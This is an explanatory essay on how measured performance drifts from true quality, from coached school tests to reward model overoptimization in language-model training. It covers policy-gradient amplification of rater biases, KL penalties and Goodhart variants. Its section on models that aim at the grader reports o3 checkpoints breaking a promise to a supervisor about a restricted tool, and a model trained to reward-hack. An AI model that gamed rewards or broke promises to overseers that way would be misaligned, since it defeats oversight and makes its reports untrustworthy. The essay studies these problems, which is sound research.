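An umpire can learn to ignore a catcher's glove, but scoring an exam with a fixed answer key can't reveal that a school has coached its students for that particular exam. In the late 1980s, Daniel Koretz of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues began studying whether high scores on such exams reflected real learning. Over four years, they examined results from several American school districts and gave students similar tests of the same subjects. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) reports wide gaps between the two sets of scores.

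In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) presented their first detailed results, mostly from third-grade students in one district. They concluded that performance on the district's high-stakes test did not generalize well to the other tests, though the size of the gap varied a good deal. They also cited a 1990 investigation by Linn, Graue and Sanders suggesting that some of the test-score gains of the late 1980s were spurious. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a separate national test, did not show the same improvement.

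Critics dispute how much this evidence shows. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the 1991 study named neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard for others to check. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that in Florida both the level of scores and their year-to-year changes were strongly correlated between high-stakes and low-stakes tests. It concluded that rising scores on states' high-stakes tests represent real learning, although yearly gains on the two kinds of test were less strongly correlated in some other places.

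But a strong correlation cannot rule out inflated scores. If coaching adds ten points to every school's results, the schools stay in the same order and the correlation does not change. The Florida result does suggest that schools there didn't differ much in how far they inflated their scores.

Economists found a similar problem in the federal job-training program in the United States. The law behind the program named higher employment and earnings and less dependence on welfare as the basic measures of success. A federal agency chose the performance measures and set standards that local agencies had to meet. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a feedback loop in which local managers learned to game the measures and the system evolved partly by trial and error.

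Gaming is hard to observe directly because managers have good reason to hide it. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes detecting it by estimating how closely a measure tracks the organization's true goal before and after the measure begins to count. If managers start to game the measure, the link should weaken. Suppose a measure is the sum of real performance and an unrelated gaming component. If the gaming component's standard deviation is half that of real performance, the measure's correlation with real performance is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 0.89. If gaming then grows until the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation falls to 0.71. An earlier version of the paper, *A General Test of Gaming*, found evidence consistent with such a fall in data from a public-sector organization.

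This test can miss gaming for the same reason that the Florida correlation can miss inflated scores. If every agency games the measure by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change. The test works best while some managers have learned to game the measure and others haven't, so it may miss the gaming that competition has spread most widely.

### How much of the gap does selection close?

People go further in exploiting evaluator biases when they compete than when they perform alone, as they do in most human studies. Advisers escalated within eight rounds, and Flowers doubled his effectiveness once he could see how he compared with others. Studies that give performers no rivals and little feedback will therefore understate what people can do in a market.

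The rapid changes came from rivalry and measurement, and blind selection seems to have contributed much less. Pitch framing was a known skill with a large benefit, and teams had decades to select for it, but they did most of the work only once they could measure it. Many professions are in a worse position than baseball was in 2008, because nobody records the true quality of an adviser's or a teacher's work after every session.

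Even with good measurements, a profession tries few variants. Only 48 catchers had at least 1,500 chances to frame pitches in both 2017 and 2018. Flowers chose among seven stances, and each one took practice. The Phillies' receiving coach told The Ringer that he would be "crazy" to expect all his catchers to catch like Flowers, and that he looked for individual traits they could borrow. Copying alone also cannot take a group beyond its best member. Someone has to try something more extreme first, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new outputs.

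Data that help performers can also help the people who run the contest. Catchers learned from tracking data which movements won strikes, but the league used such data to grade umpires and later to overturn their calls. The job-training agency revised its measures after managers learned to game them. These responses took years, as did the adaptation they were meant to stop.

A policy in training can move much further before anyone responds. Its reward model usually stays fixed during a run, like the school test's formula, so it doesn't adjust when the policy exploits it. The developer can replace the reward model afterwards, much as the job-training agency changed its measures, but by then the policy has already exploited the old one.

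## How does policy optimization find and amplify what raters reward?

Policy optimization can exploit a rater's bias without anyone identifying it, whereas a baseball catcher who wants more strikes called has to work out which of his movements influence the umpire. Each update makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, so any feature that occurs more often in the high-scoring outputs becomes more common.

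### The update

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the parameters in the direction

average of (r(y) − r̄) × ∇ log π(y).

Here π is the policy, y is one of its outputs, r(y) is the reward for that output, and r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of y fastest. An output that scores 0.3 above average moves the parameters in that direction, and one that scores 0.3 below average moves them in the opposite direction.

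If long outputs score slightly better on average, the updates they produce share an effect, such as lowering the chance that the answer ends after each sentence. Over many samples this shared effect adds up, while changes towards features unrelated to the reward mostly cancel out. The update formula has no term for length and applies to length, layout, confidence and every other feature at once, whereas a student has to suspect a particular feature before testing it.

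The policy also gets far more feedback than a student. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic questions for 100 updates. Each update used 16 questions and eight answers to each, so even this small experiment produced 12,800 scored answers. A student writing one essay a week would need 246 years to collect as many grades. The training method also compares each answer with others to the same question, which removes the variation between topics that makes a student's grades hard to interpret.

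Soubki and colleagues also derive an exact formula for how an update changes any trait of the outputs. Let s(y) be the amount of the trait in output y, and let ω(y) be the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of y. The new average of the trait is the old policy's average of ω × s. Since ω itself averages 1,

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Biologists call this the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. It also underlies the earlier calculation that the cue rises by about 0.04 standard deviations a year in a profession that loses its lowest-rated tenth each year. If a policy moved by the same amount at each update, it would shift the cue by four standard deviations in 100 updates, a change that would take the profession 100 years.

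Training can amplify a trait that earns no reward itself if the trait is more common in the outputs that training makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In their experiment, the prompts included a hint from the user about the right answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but the researchers varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. When hints are usually right, answers that agree with them are correct more often, so training can reinforce agreement as well as arithmetic. The researchers then measured how far wrong hints swayed the model's answers. The Price equation closely accounted for the changes in this tendency during training.

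### From 10% to 94%

Suppose a policy writes long answers 10% of the time and short ones 90% of the time, and long answers earn 0.1 more reward on average. Under the reward model's formula, that difference means raters choose the long answer only 52.5% of the time. Someone would need about 3,100 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split, by the standard of proof used for the student's essays.

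Let p be the share of long answers. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the long style, log(p / (1 − p)), is

p(1 − p) × 0.1.

This is 0.009 at the start and 0.025 when the styles are equally common. Training therefore spreads a rare style slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once the alternative becomes rare.

Without a KL penalty, the share would keep rising towards 100%. With a penalty of β = 0.02, the objective is 0.1p minus 0.02 times the KL divergence. Its slope with respect to p is

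0.1 − 0.02 × (rise in log-odds),

which reaches zero when the log-odds have risen by 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. They started at log(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.2, so they end at 2.8, and the long style's share is about 94%.

To see why the policy settles there, it helps to include the penalty in the reward for each output, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, do:

adjusted reward = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

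where π₀ is the starting policy. At a share of 94%, a long answer is 9.4 times as likely as before, which costs it 0.045. A short answer has become much rarer and earns a credit of 0.055. The two adjustments together cancel the long style's advantage of 0.1, so there is no longer any net push in either direction.

### The regularized optimum

The same reasoning works for any number of outputs. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all outputs of

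π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

Now define a policy π\* by

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*, the starting policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

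*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes this as exponential tilting and finds that it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality. Every extra β of reward multiplies an output's probability by e (about 2.7) relative to the alternatives, whether the reward comes from a better argument or a longer one.

The size of a bias therefore matters only relative to β. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies if one assigns larger reward differences.

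Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO has the same problem because its formula assumes the same optimum. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at that optimum rather than throughout training, so it overfits more easily than PPO.

### How far a cue moves

Many cues vary continuously. Suppose a cue z has a standard normal distribution under the starting policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is bz, where b is the rater's sensitivity. The starting density is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the optimum is proportional to

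exp(−z²/2 + bz/β) = exp(−(z − b/β)²/2) × a constant.

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean has moved from 0 to b/β. The KL divergence between the two distributions is (b/β)²/2.

With b = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the mean moves by four standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 8 nats (the unit when KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms). The mean moved by the same amount in the first worked example, where the model gained 0.8 points. The penalty is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, half of that gain.

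Training raises the share of outputs more than four standard deviations above the original mean from about one in 31,600 to half. Yet a KL divergence of 8 nats averages only 0.04 nats per token over a 200-token answer. A policy can therefore shift a feature of the whole answer a long way through small changes to the probability of each token.

A policy can exploit several biases together. If the rater rewards four independent cues equally, each of them moves by b/β.

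A cue that earns no reward can still shift if it is correlated with one that does. If the correlation is 0.5 in the starting policy's outputs, the unrewarded cue will rise by half as much as the rewarded one, or two standard deviations in this example. This may help explain why a length penalty made the model overconfident in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, while confidence stayed at its starting level in training without the penalty. Perhaps shorter answers tended to leave out caveats, so selecting for brevity also selected for confidence.

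Real training need not match the formula closely. If displacement is b/β, tripling the KL penalty β should cut it to a third. But when Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, length rose by 20 tokens instead of 130, less than a sixth as much. Training may have stopped before it reached the optimum, and the reward may not have risen linearly with length. A linear reward is especially doubtful far from the starting point, where quality may already be falling.

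### The equivalent in drafts

Best-of-n sampling shows how much work these displacements would take a person. Suppose a student writes several drafts that vary randomly in some cue and submits the one with the most of it. With two drafts, the submitted one is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Each further standard deviation takes many more drafts.

| Displacement, in standard deviations | Share of original outputs beyond it | KL cost at the optimum, in nats | Drafts needed to reach it on average |
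|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 4.5 | About 440 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 8 | About 20,000 |

A student who spent half an hour on each draft would need almost five years of full-time work to produce 20,000 drafts of one essay. Even this assumes that the student picks the draft by the cue alone. If the student instead picks by a predicted grade that correlates at 0.5 with the cue, the best of 20,000 drafts will move the cue by only two standard deviations.

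The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.9 nats for 20,000 drafts. The regularized optimum reaches the same displacement at 8 nats. More importantly, best-of-n must generate all the extra drafts again for every new prompt, whereas a trained policy produces the shifted output on its first attempt.

However, people do not have to rely on random variation. A student who knows that the teacher likes long essays can write a longer one. The number of drafts measures how hard it is to move a cue by selection alone, and matters most for cues that people have not noticed or cannot control. When people know the cue and can easily change it, how far they go depends on their time, honesty and fear of detection, as discussed earlier.

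### What limits the shift

Reinforcement can only act on outputs that the policy produces. If no output shows a trait, the trait's covariance with anything is zero. Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a simulated policy that such a trait neither rises nor falls. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point, that exploration determines which parts of the policy space the reward evaluates.

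A style's initial rarity also limits how common it can become. In the example with two styles, training multiplied the odds of the long style by e⁵, or 148. If the long style had started at one answer in a thousand, the same advantage and penalty would have raised it to only 13%. If it had started at one in a million, it would have ended at one in 6,700, and a run of 12,800 samples would probably never have produced it.

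This limit is weaker for a cue that varies continuously, because the range of outputs shifts as the policy changes. At first, an output more than four standard deviations above the original mean is extremely rare. Once the mean has risen by two standard deviations, one sample in 44 exceeds that level. Training can therefore carry a cue well past anything in the first batch of samples. The limit also matters little for the biases most relevant here, since length, fluency, confidence and agreement all vary in ordinary text.

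The KL penalty limits the shift more directly. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as preference collapse. A large β prevents this, but it penalizes useful changes at the same rate as padding.

Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. If each update multiplies the probability of every output by e^(ηr(y)) and then rescales, where η sets the step size, the policy after t updates is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(ηt·r(y)). This is the regularized optimum for β = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.2, a hundred updates without a penalty would produce the same policy as the optimum with a penalty of 0.05, and fifty updates would match a penalty of 0.1. Updates to a real neural network only approximate this, because changing the parameters for one output also changes the probabilities of others.

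Fresh ratings of the policy's latest outputs can correct a reward model that overestimates how much people like long answers. But if the raters do prefer longer answers, the retrained reward model will learn the same bias, and the next round of training will again push the policy toward longer answers.

### Models that aim at the grader

The process described so far does not require the model to have any idea of what a rater is. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing system whose boat spun in circles because this earned reward. Meinke calls this reward-hacking, which means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, by contrast, a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave exactly as intended, for instance if it decides not to cheat because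 the grader would probably notice.

Reward-seeking would weaken the limit on exploration. A model that has learned about a grader's preference from documents could act on it without first producing the preferred feature by chance and being rewarded for it. It would resemble the Swiss participants who faked more after reading how personality tests are scored.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They used versions saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other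 copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it.

The design depends on the conflict between the two authorities. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, the model might have adopted the style because it inferred that users would like it too.

The styles were arbitrary, such as single or double quotation marks, and didn't affect the quality of the code. Later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

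The researchers then tried a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could only complete its task by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, their full paper, gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
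|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it received any of the documents. The large change came from documents describing a grader who rewards honesty. In the die-rolling experiments, many people passed up money even when nobody could catch them lying, whereas the late version's honesty seems to have depended much more on what the grader wanted.

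To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of another OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure showed each copy favouring the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

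These results come mostly from coding tasks, and the upward trend in o3 varied across evaluations. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Differences in training might explain this. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can gain from training in every environment, whereas a trick that works in only one of ten environments gains from a tenth of the training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical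 framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They intend such measurements to help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

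## When does a rewarded feature come apart from quality?

A policy can shift a cue, such as answer length, by four standard deviations without getting worse. If longer answers are better, a model trained to write them may improve, though less than its score does. The outcome depends on how quality changes with the cue far outside the ordinary range and on the kinds of error the rater makes there.

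### When the proxy only disappoints

Suppose a cue and quality have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations. An output whose cue is z above average then has an expected quality of

ρ × z.

Expected quality rises linearly with the cue, so it keeps rising however far the cue moves. The regularized optimum only reweights the starting policy's outputs by their reward, which preserves the relationship between cue and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, moving the cue up four standard deviations raises average quality by two. Only one in 31,600 of the starting policy's outputs has that much of the cue, while one in 44 is that good. The policy has therefore improved a lot, but much less than someone judging by the cue alone would think.

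Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the version that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals quality plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and do not play in the league.

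If the noise is normal and independent of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gain in quality of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and noise have equal variances, expected quality rises half as much as the score. The fraction is always positive, so expected quality never falls as the score rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But if the noise is equally large for all outputs, discounting corrects the developer's expectations without changing how the outputs rank.

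All this assumes that the cue still accompanies the quality it usually indicates. A student who pads an essay breaks that link, as did the researchers who padded peer reviews without covering anything new. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as causal Goodhart. Training may also break the link, since an update also changes the probabilities of outputs that the policy has never sampled. The policy could learn to write more words without the extra information that used to come with them.

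### When quality turns down

Now suppose that a rater rewards a cue at a constant rate, but too much of it does harm:

rating = 0.5z

quality = 0.5z − 0.1z².

Across ordinary outputs, where z is standard normal, the rating has a variance of 0.25, quality has a variance of 0.27, and their covariance is 0.25. Their correlation is therefore 0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.27), or about 0.96. The rating would count as an excellent measure of quality in almost any validation study.

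| Displacement, in standard deviations | Rating | Quality | Share of ordinary outputs beyond it | KL penalty β that leads there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1 in 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 in 6 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 in 161 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.1 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.6 | 1 in a billion | 0.083 |

Quality peaks at a displacement of 2.5 standard deviations, returns to the level of an ordinary output at 5, and is well below that level at 6, while the rating keeps rising. The last column uses the earlier result that a policy's displacement is the rater's sensitivity divided by β. Halving the penalty β from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the rating but erases the gain in quality.

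A person who raises the cue by half a standard deviation gains 0.225 in quality and 0.25 in the rating. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across people, an experiment would need about 25,000 people in each group to distinguish the two gains by the usual statistical standard. In practice, the bias does no harm to people who exploit it this little.

A study of natural differences between people does better, because it includes some people far from average. With an independent measure of quality and about 300 people, it could show that the curve bends, but not where it turns down. Even if the researchers knew the initial slope exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the curvature would put the peak between about 1.5 and 8 standard deviations. Only about two of the 300 people would be past the true peak, and nobody would be near the point where the whole gain disappears.

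Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. They describe two ways it can happen. In model insufficiency, the measure leaves out terms that are small in the observed range and large outside it, like the 0.1z² here. In a change of regime, the relationship differs beyond some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. If quality followed a straight line up to four standard deviations and then collapsed, a study of any realistic number of people would find no bend.

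*Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. Human studies are therefore better evidence of whether raters over-reward a cue than of how much harm a policy would do by optimizing for it.

### Where the raters' own curve turns

Raters may also get tired of a cue. If readers mark down an answer that runs to 3,000 words, and the reward reflects this, then a policy has no reason to go beyond the length they like best. With a KL penalty, it stops earlier, around the point where

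slope of the rating = β × displacement.

The left side is what a little more of the cue earns, and the right side is what it costs in KL divergence.

Suppose the raters notice half of the harm from excess, so that the rating is 0.5z − 0.05z², while quality follows the same formula as before. The rating peaks at 5 standard deviations. Without a penalty, the policy settles there, and quality is no better than in an ordinary output. With β = 0.1, the policy settles at 2.5 standard deviations, which happens to be where quality is highest. With the same penalty and a straight-line rating, it would settle at 5, so a curve in the rating that is barely visible among ordinary outputs can halve how far the policy moves.

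| Share of the harm that raters notice | Where the rating peaks, in standard deviations | Quality there |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 12.5 | −9.4 |

For curves of this shape, unlimited optimization does no net harm as long as raters notice at least half of the damage. If they notice less than half, the loss grows quickly. A bias can therefore be fairly harmless even under strong optimization if ratings peak close to where quality peaks.

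Ratings can also level off without falling as a cue increases. The incentive to add more of the cue then weakens, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near the point where ratings flatten. Without a penalty, nothing discourages the policy from overusing the cue, and its use may keep growing if the cue is correlated with something else that earns reward.

In the padding experiment, reviewers gave higher ratings to versions nearly three times the ordinary length than to versions of ordinary length. The experiment tested only these two lengths, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would have preferred a length in between.

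Human limits also help only if the reward model learns them. If its training comparisons contain few overlong answers, it may keep giving higher scores to longer ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this possibility and reports cases of optimized policies writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for evaluators in general. Optimization then stops at the point the reward model scores highest, which may be far beyond the point raters prefer.

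### Rare but enormous errors

In the examples so far, the error grows smoothly with the cue. A reward model might also give absurdly high scores to a few strange outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can protect against such errors. It treats the score as true quality plus an error and examines how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

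A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that instead produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by 1.5, because the average error above 1,000 is 1,500. The KL divergence is only about

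0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) − 0.001 = 0.013 nats.

With a normal error of the same standard deviation, the same gain would require 1.5 nats, more than a hundred times as much. The heavy-tailed policy could raise its average score by the same 1.5 with less than 0.00003 nats if it produced errors above a million once in a million outputs.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error in the reward has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while true quality barely changes. The KL penalty fails to prevent this because it grows with the logarithm of the change in probability, and the size of the error grows much faster. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that the trained policy is no better than the starting one, not that it is much worse.

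Other penalties may work better than KL. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a result by Huang and colleagues that χ² regularization provides guarantees that KL regularization cannot. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in probability over the starting policy's outputs. It is about 1,000 for the move from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and about a million for the move to errors above a million. The χ² penalty is therefore larger for the more extreme exploit, whereas the KL penalty is smaller.

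When a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising it, the effect on quality also depends on the tail of the error in the score. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. But if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, average quality falls back to its starting level, because nearly all the top scores come from huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and quality are even negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has.

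Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.026 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. They could not search all possible strings, but these results suggest that rare, enormous errors were not the main problem in such models.

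However, light-tailed error does not guarantee safety. The theorems showing that it is safe require the error to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. In the example where the reward is 0.5z and quality is 0.5z − 0.1z², the error of 0.1z² is light-tailed, but quality still collapses because the same cue causes both the error and the harm.

A scoring error can do damage even when it averages zero at every level of quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for outputs more than one standard deviation from average, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. As the threshold rises, nearly all the top scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors, because these are far more common than outputs whose quality is that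 high. Even very strong selection therefore rarely picks outputs more than one standard deviation better than average. For rater bias, this dependence between error and quality is probably a greater concern than heavy tails, since an answer's length or confidence affects both its rating and its quality.

### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Having people judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed six-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

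The gold score rose and then fell as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, increased. In the normal example, d is proportional to displacement. A different formula fitted each method of optimization, with constants A and B that depend on the proxy model and the method. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
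|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d × (A − B × d) | d × (A − B × log d) |
| Distance at the peak | A / 2B | e^(A/B − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | A² / 4B | B × e^(A/B − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the worked example. In that example z = √2 × d, so quality of 0.5z − 0.1z² becomes d × (0.71 − 0.2d), which peaks at a KL divergence of 3.1 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly after its peak, and its gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

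Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. For the horizontal axis, they used the formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes that this formula is, strictly speaking, an upper bound. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

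One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, so single questions don't follow the smooth average curve.

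Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization under the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods' curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

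Larger proxy models had smaller values of B, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Normally distributed, independent noise cannot explain the fall in quality after the peak, because expected quality would keep rising under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy leaves the region where the proxy learned to match the gold model. They interpret part of the shortfall before the peak as regressional Goodhart. If so, training a new reward model on the latest outputs should help with the fall but not with that part of the shortfall. Under their simplifying assumptions, using k successive reward models would let the policy move k times as far before quality peaks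 and gain k times as much quality. They expect this relationship to fail when k is large.

The general pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them too. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. Hedging against errors in the reward model can raise the peak. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), PPO's gold score peaked at 1.20, and a method that hedges this way peaked at 1.43.

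Gao and colleagues use the gold model to define quality, so their curves measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. The curves do not measure how far human judgements depart from what people want, which they name as the main limitation of their work. If the gold model had learned to over-reward length from the human comparisons it was trained on, longer answers would count as a real improvement. The curves may therefore peak later and higher than true quality would.

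### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, they prove that in a simplified model

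gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to any one prompt.

One limit comes from K. As in the normal example, a divergence of K moves the mean by √(2K) standard deviations. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of those, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data contain no more information for further optimization to use.

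If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations. With 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000, the maximum would be 5.2, little more than a third higher. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which adds about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

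The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. Each proxy's peak gold score was measured on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidate responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

The evidence for the square root is less decisive. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and it fitted slightly better than the proposed √(log M) rule when the preferences were noisy. The proposed rule explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation there, less than the 97% to 99% given in the paper's abstract. The experiments do clearly show that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly.

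The earlier formulas treated A and B as constants to fit for each proxy, but the new result derives part of the peak's position from how much information the comparisons provide. The theory also suggests that a fall after the peak is avoidable in principle. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, which already discounts scores that the data don't support, so a larger KL budget may not improve expected quality further but cannot reduce it. Real reward models don't discount unsupported scores as reliably, and their gold scores can fall after the peak.

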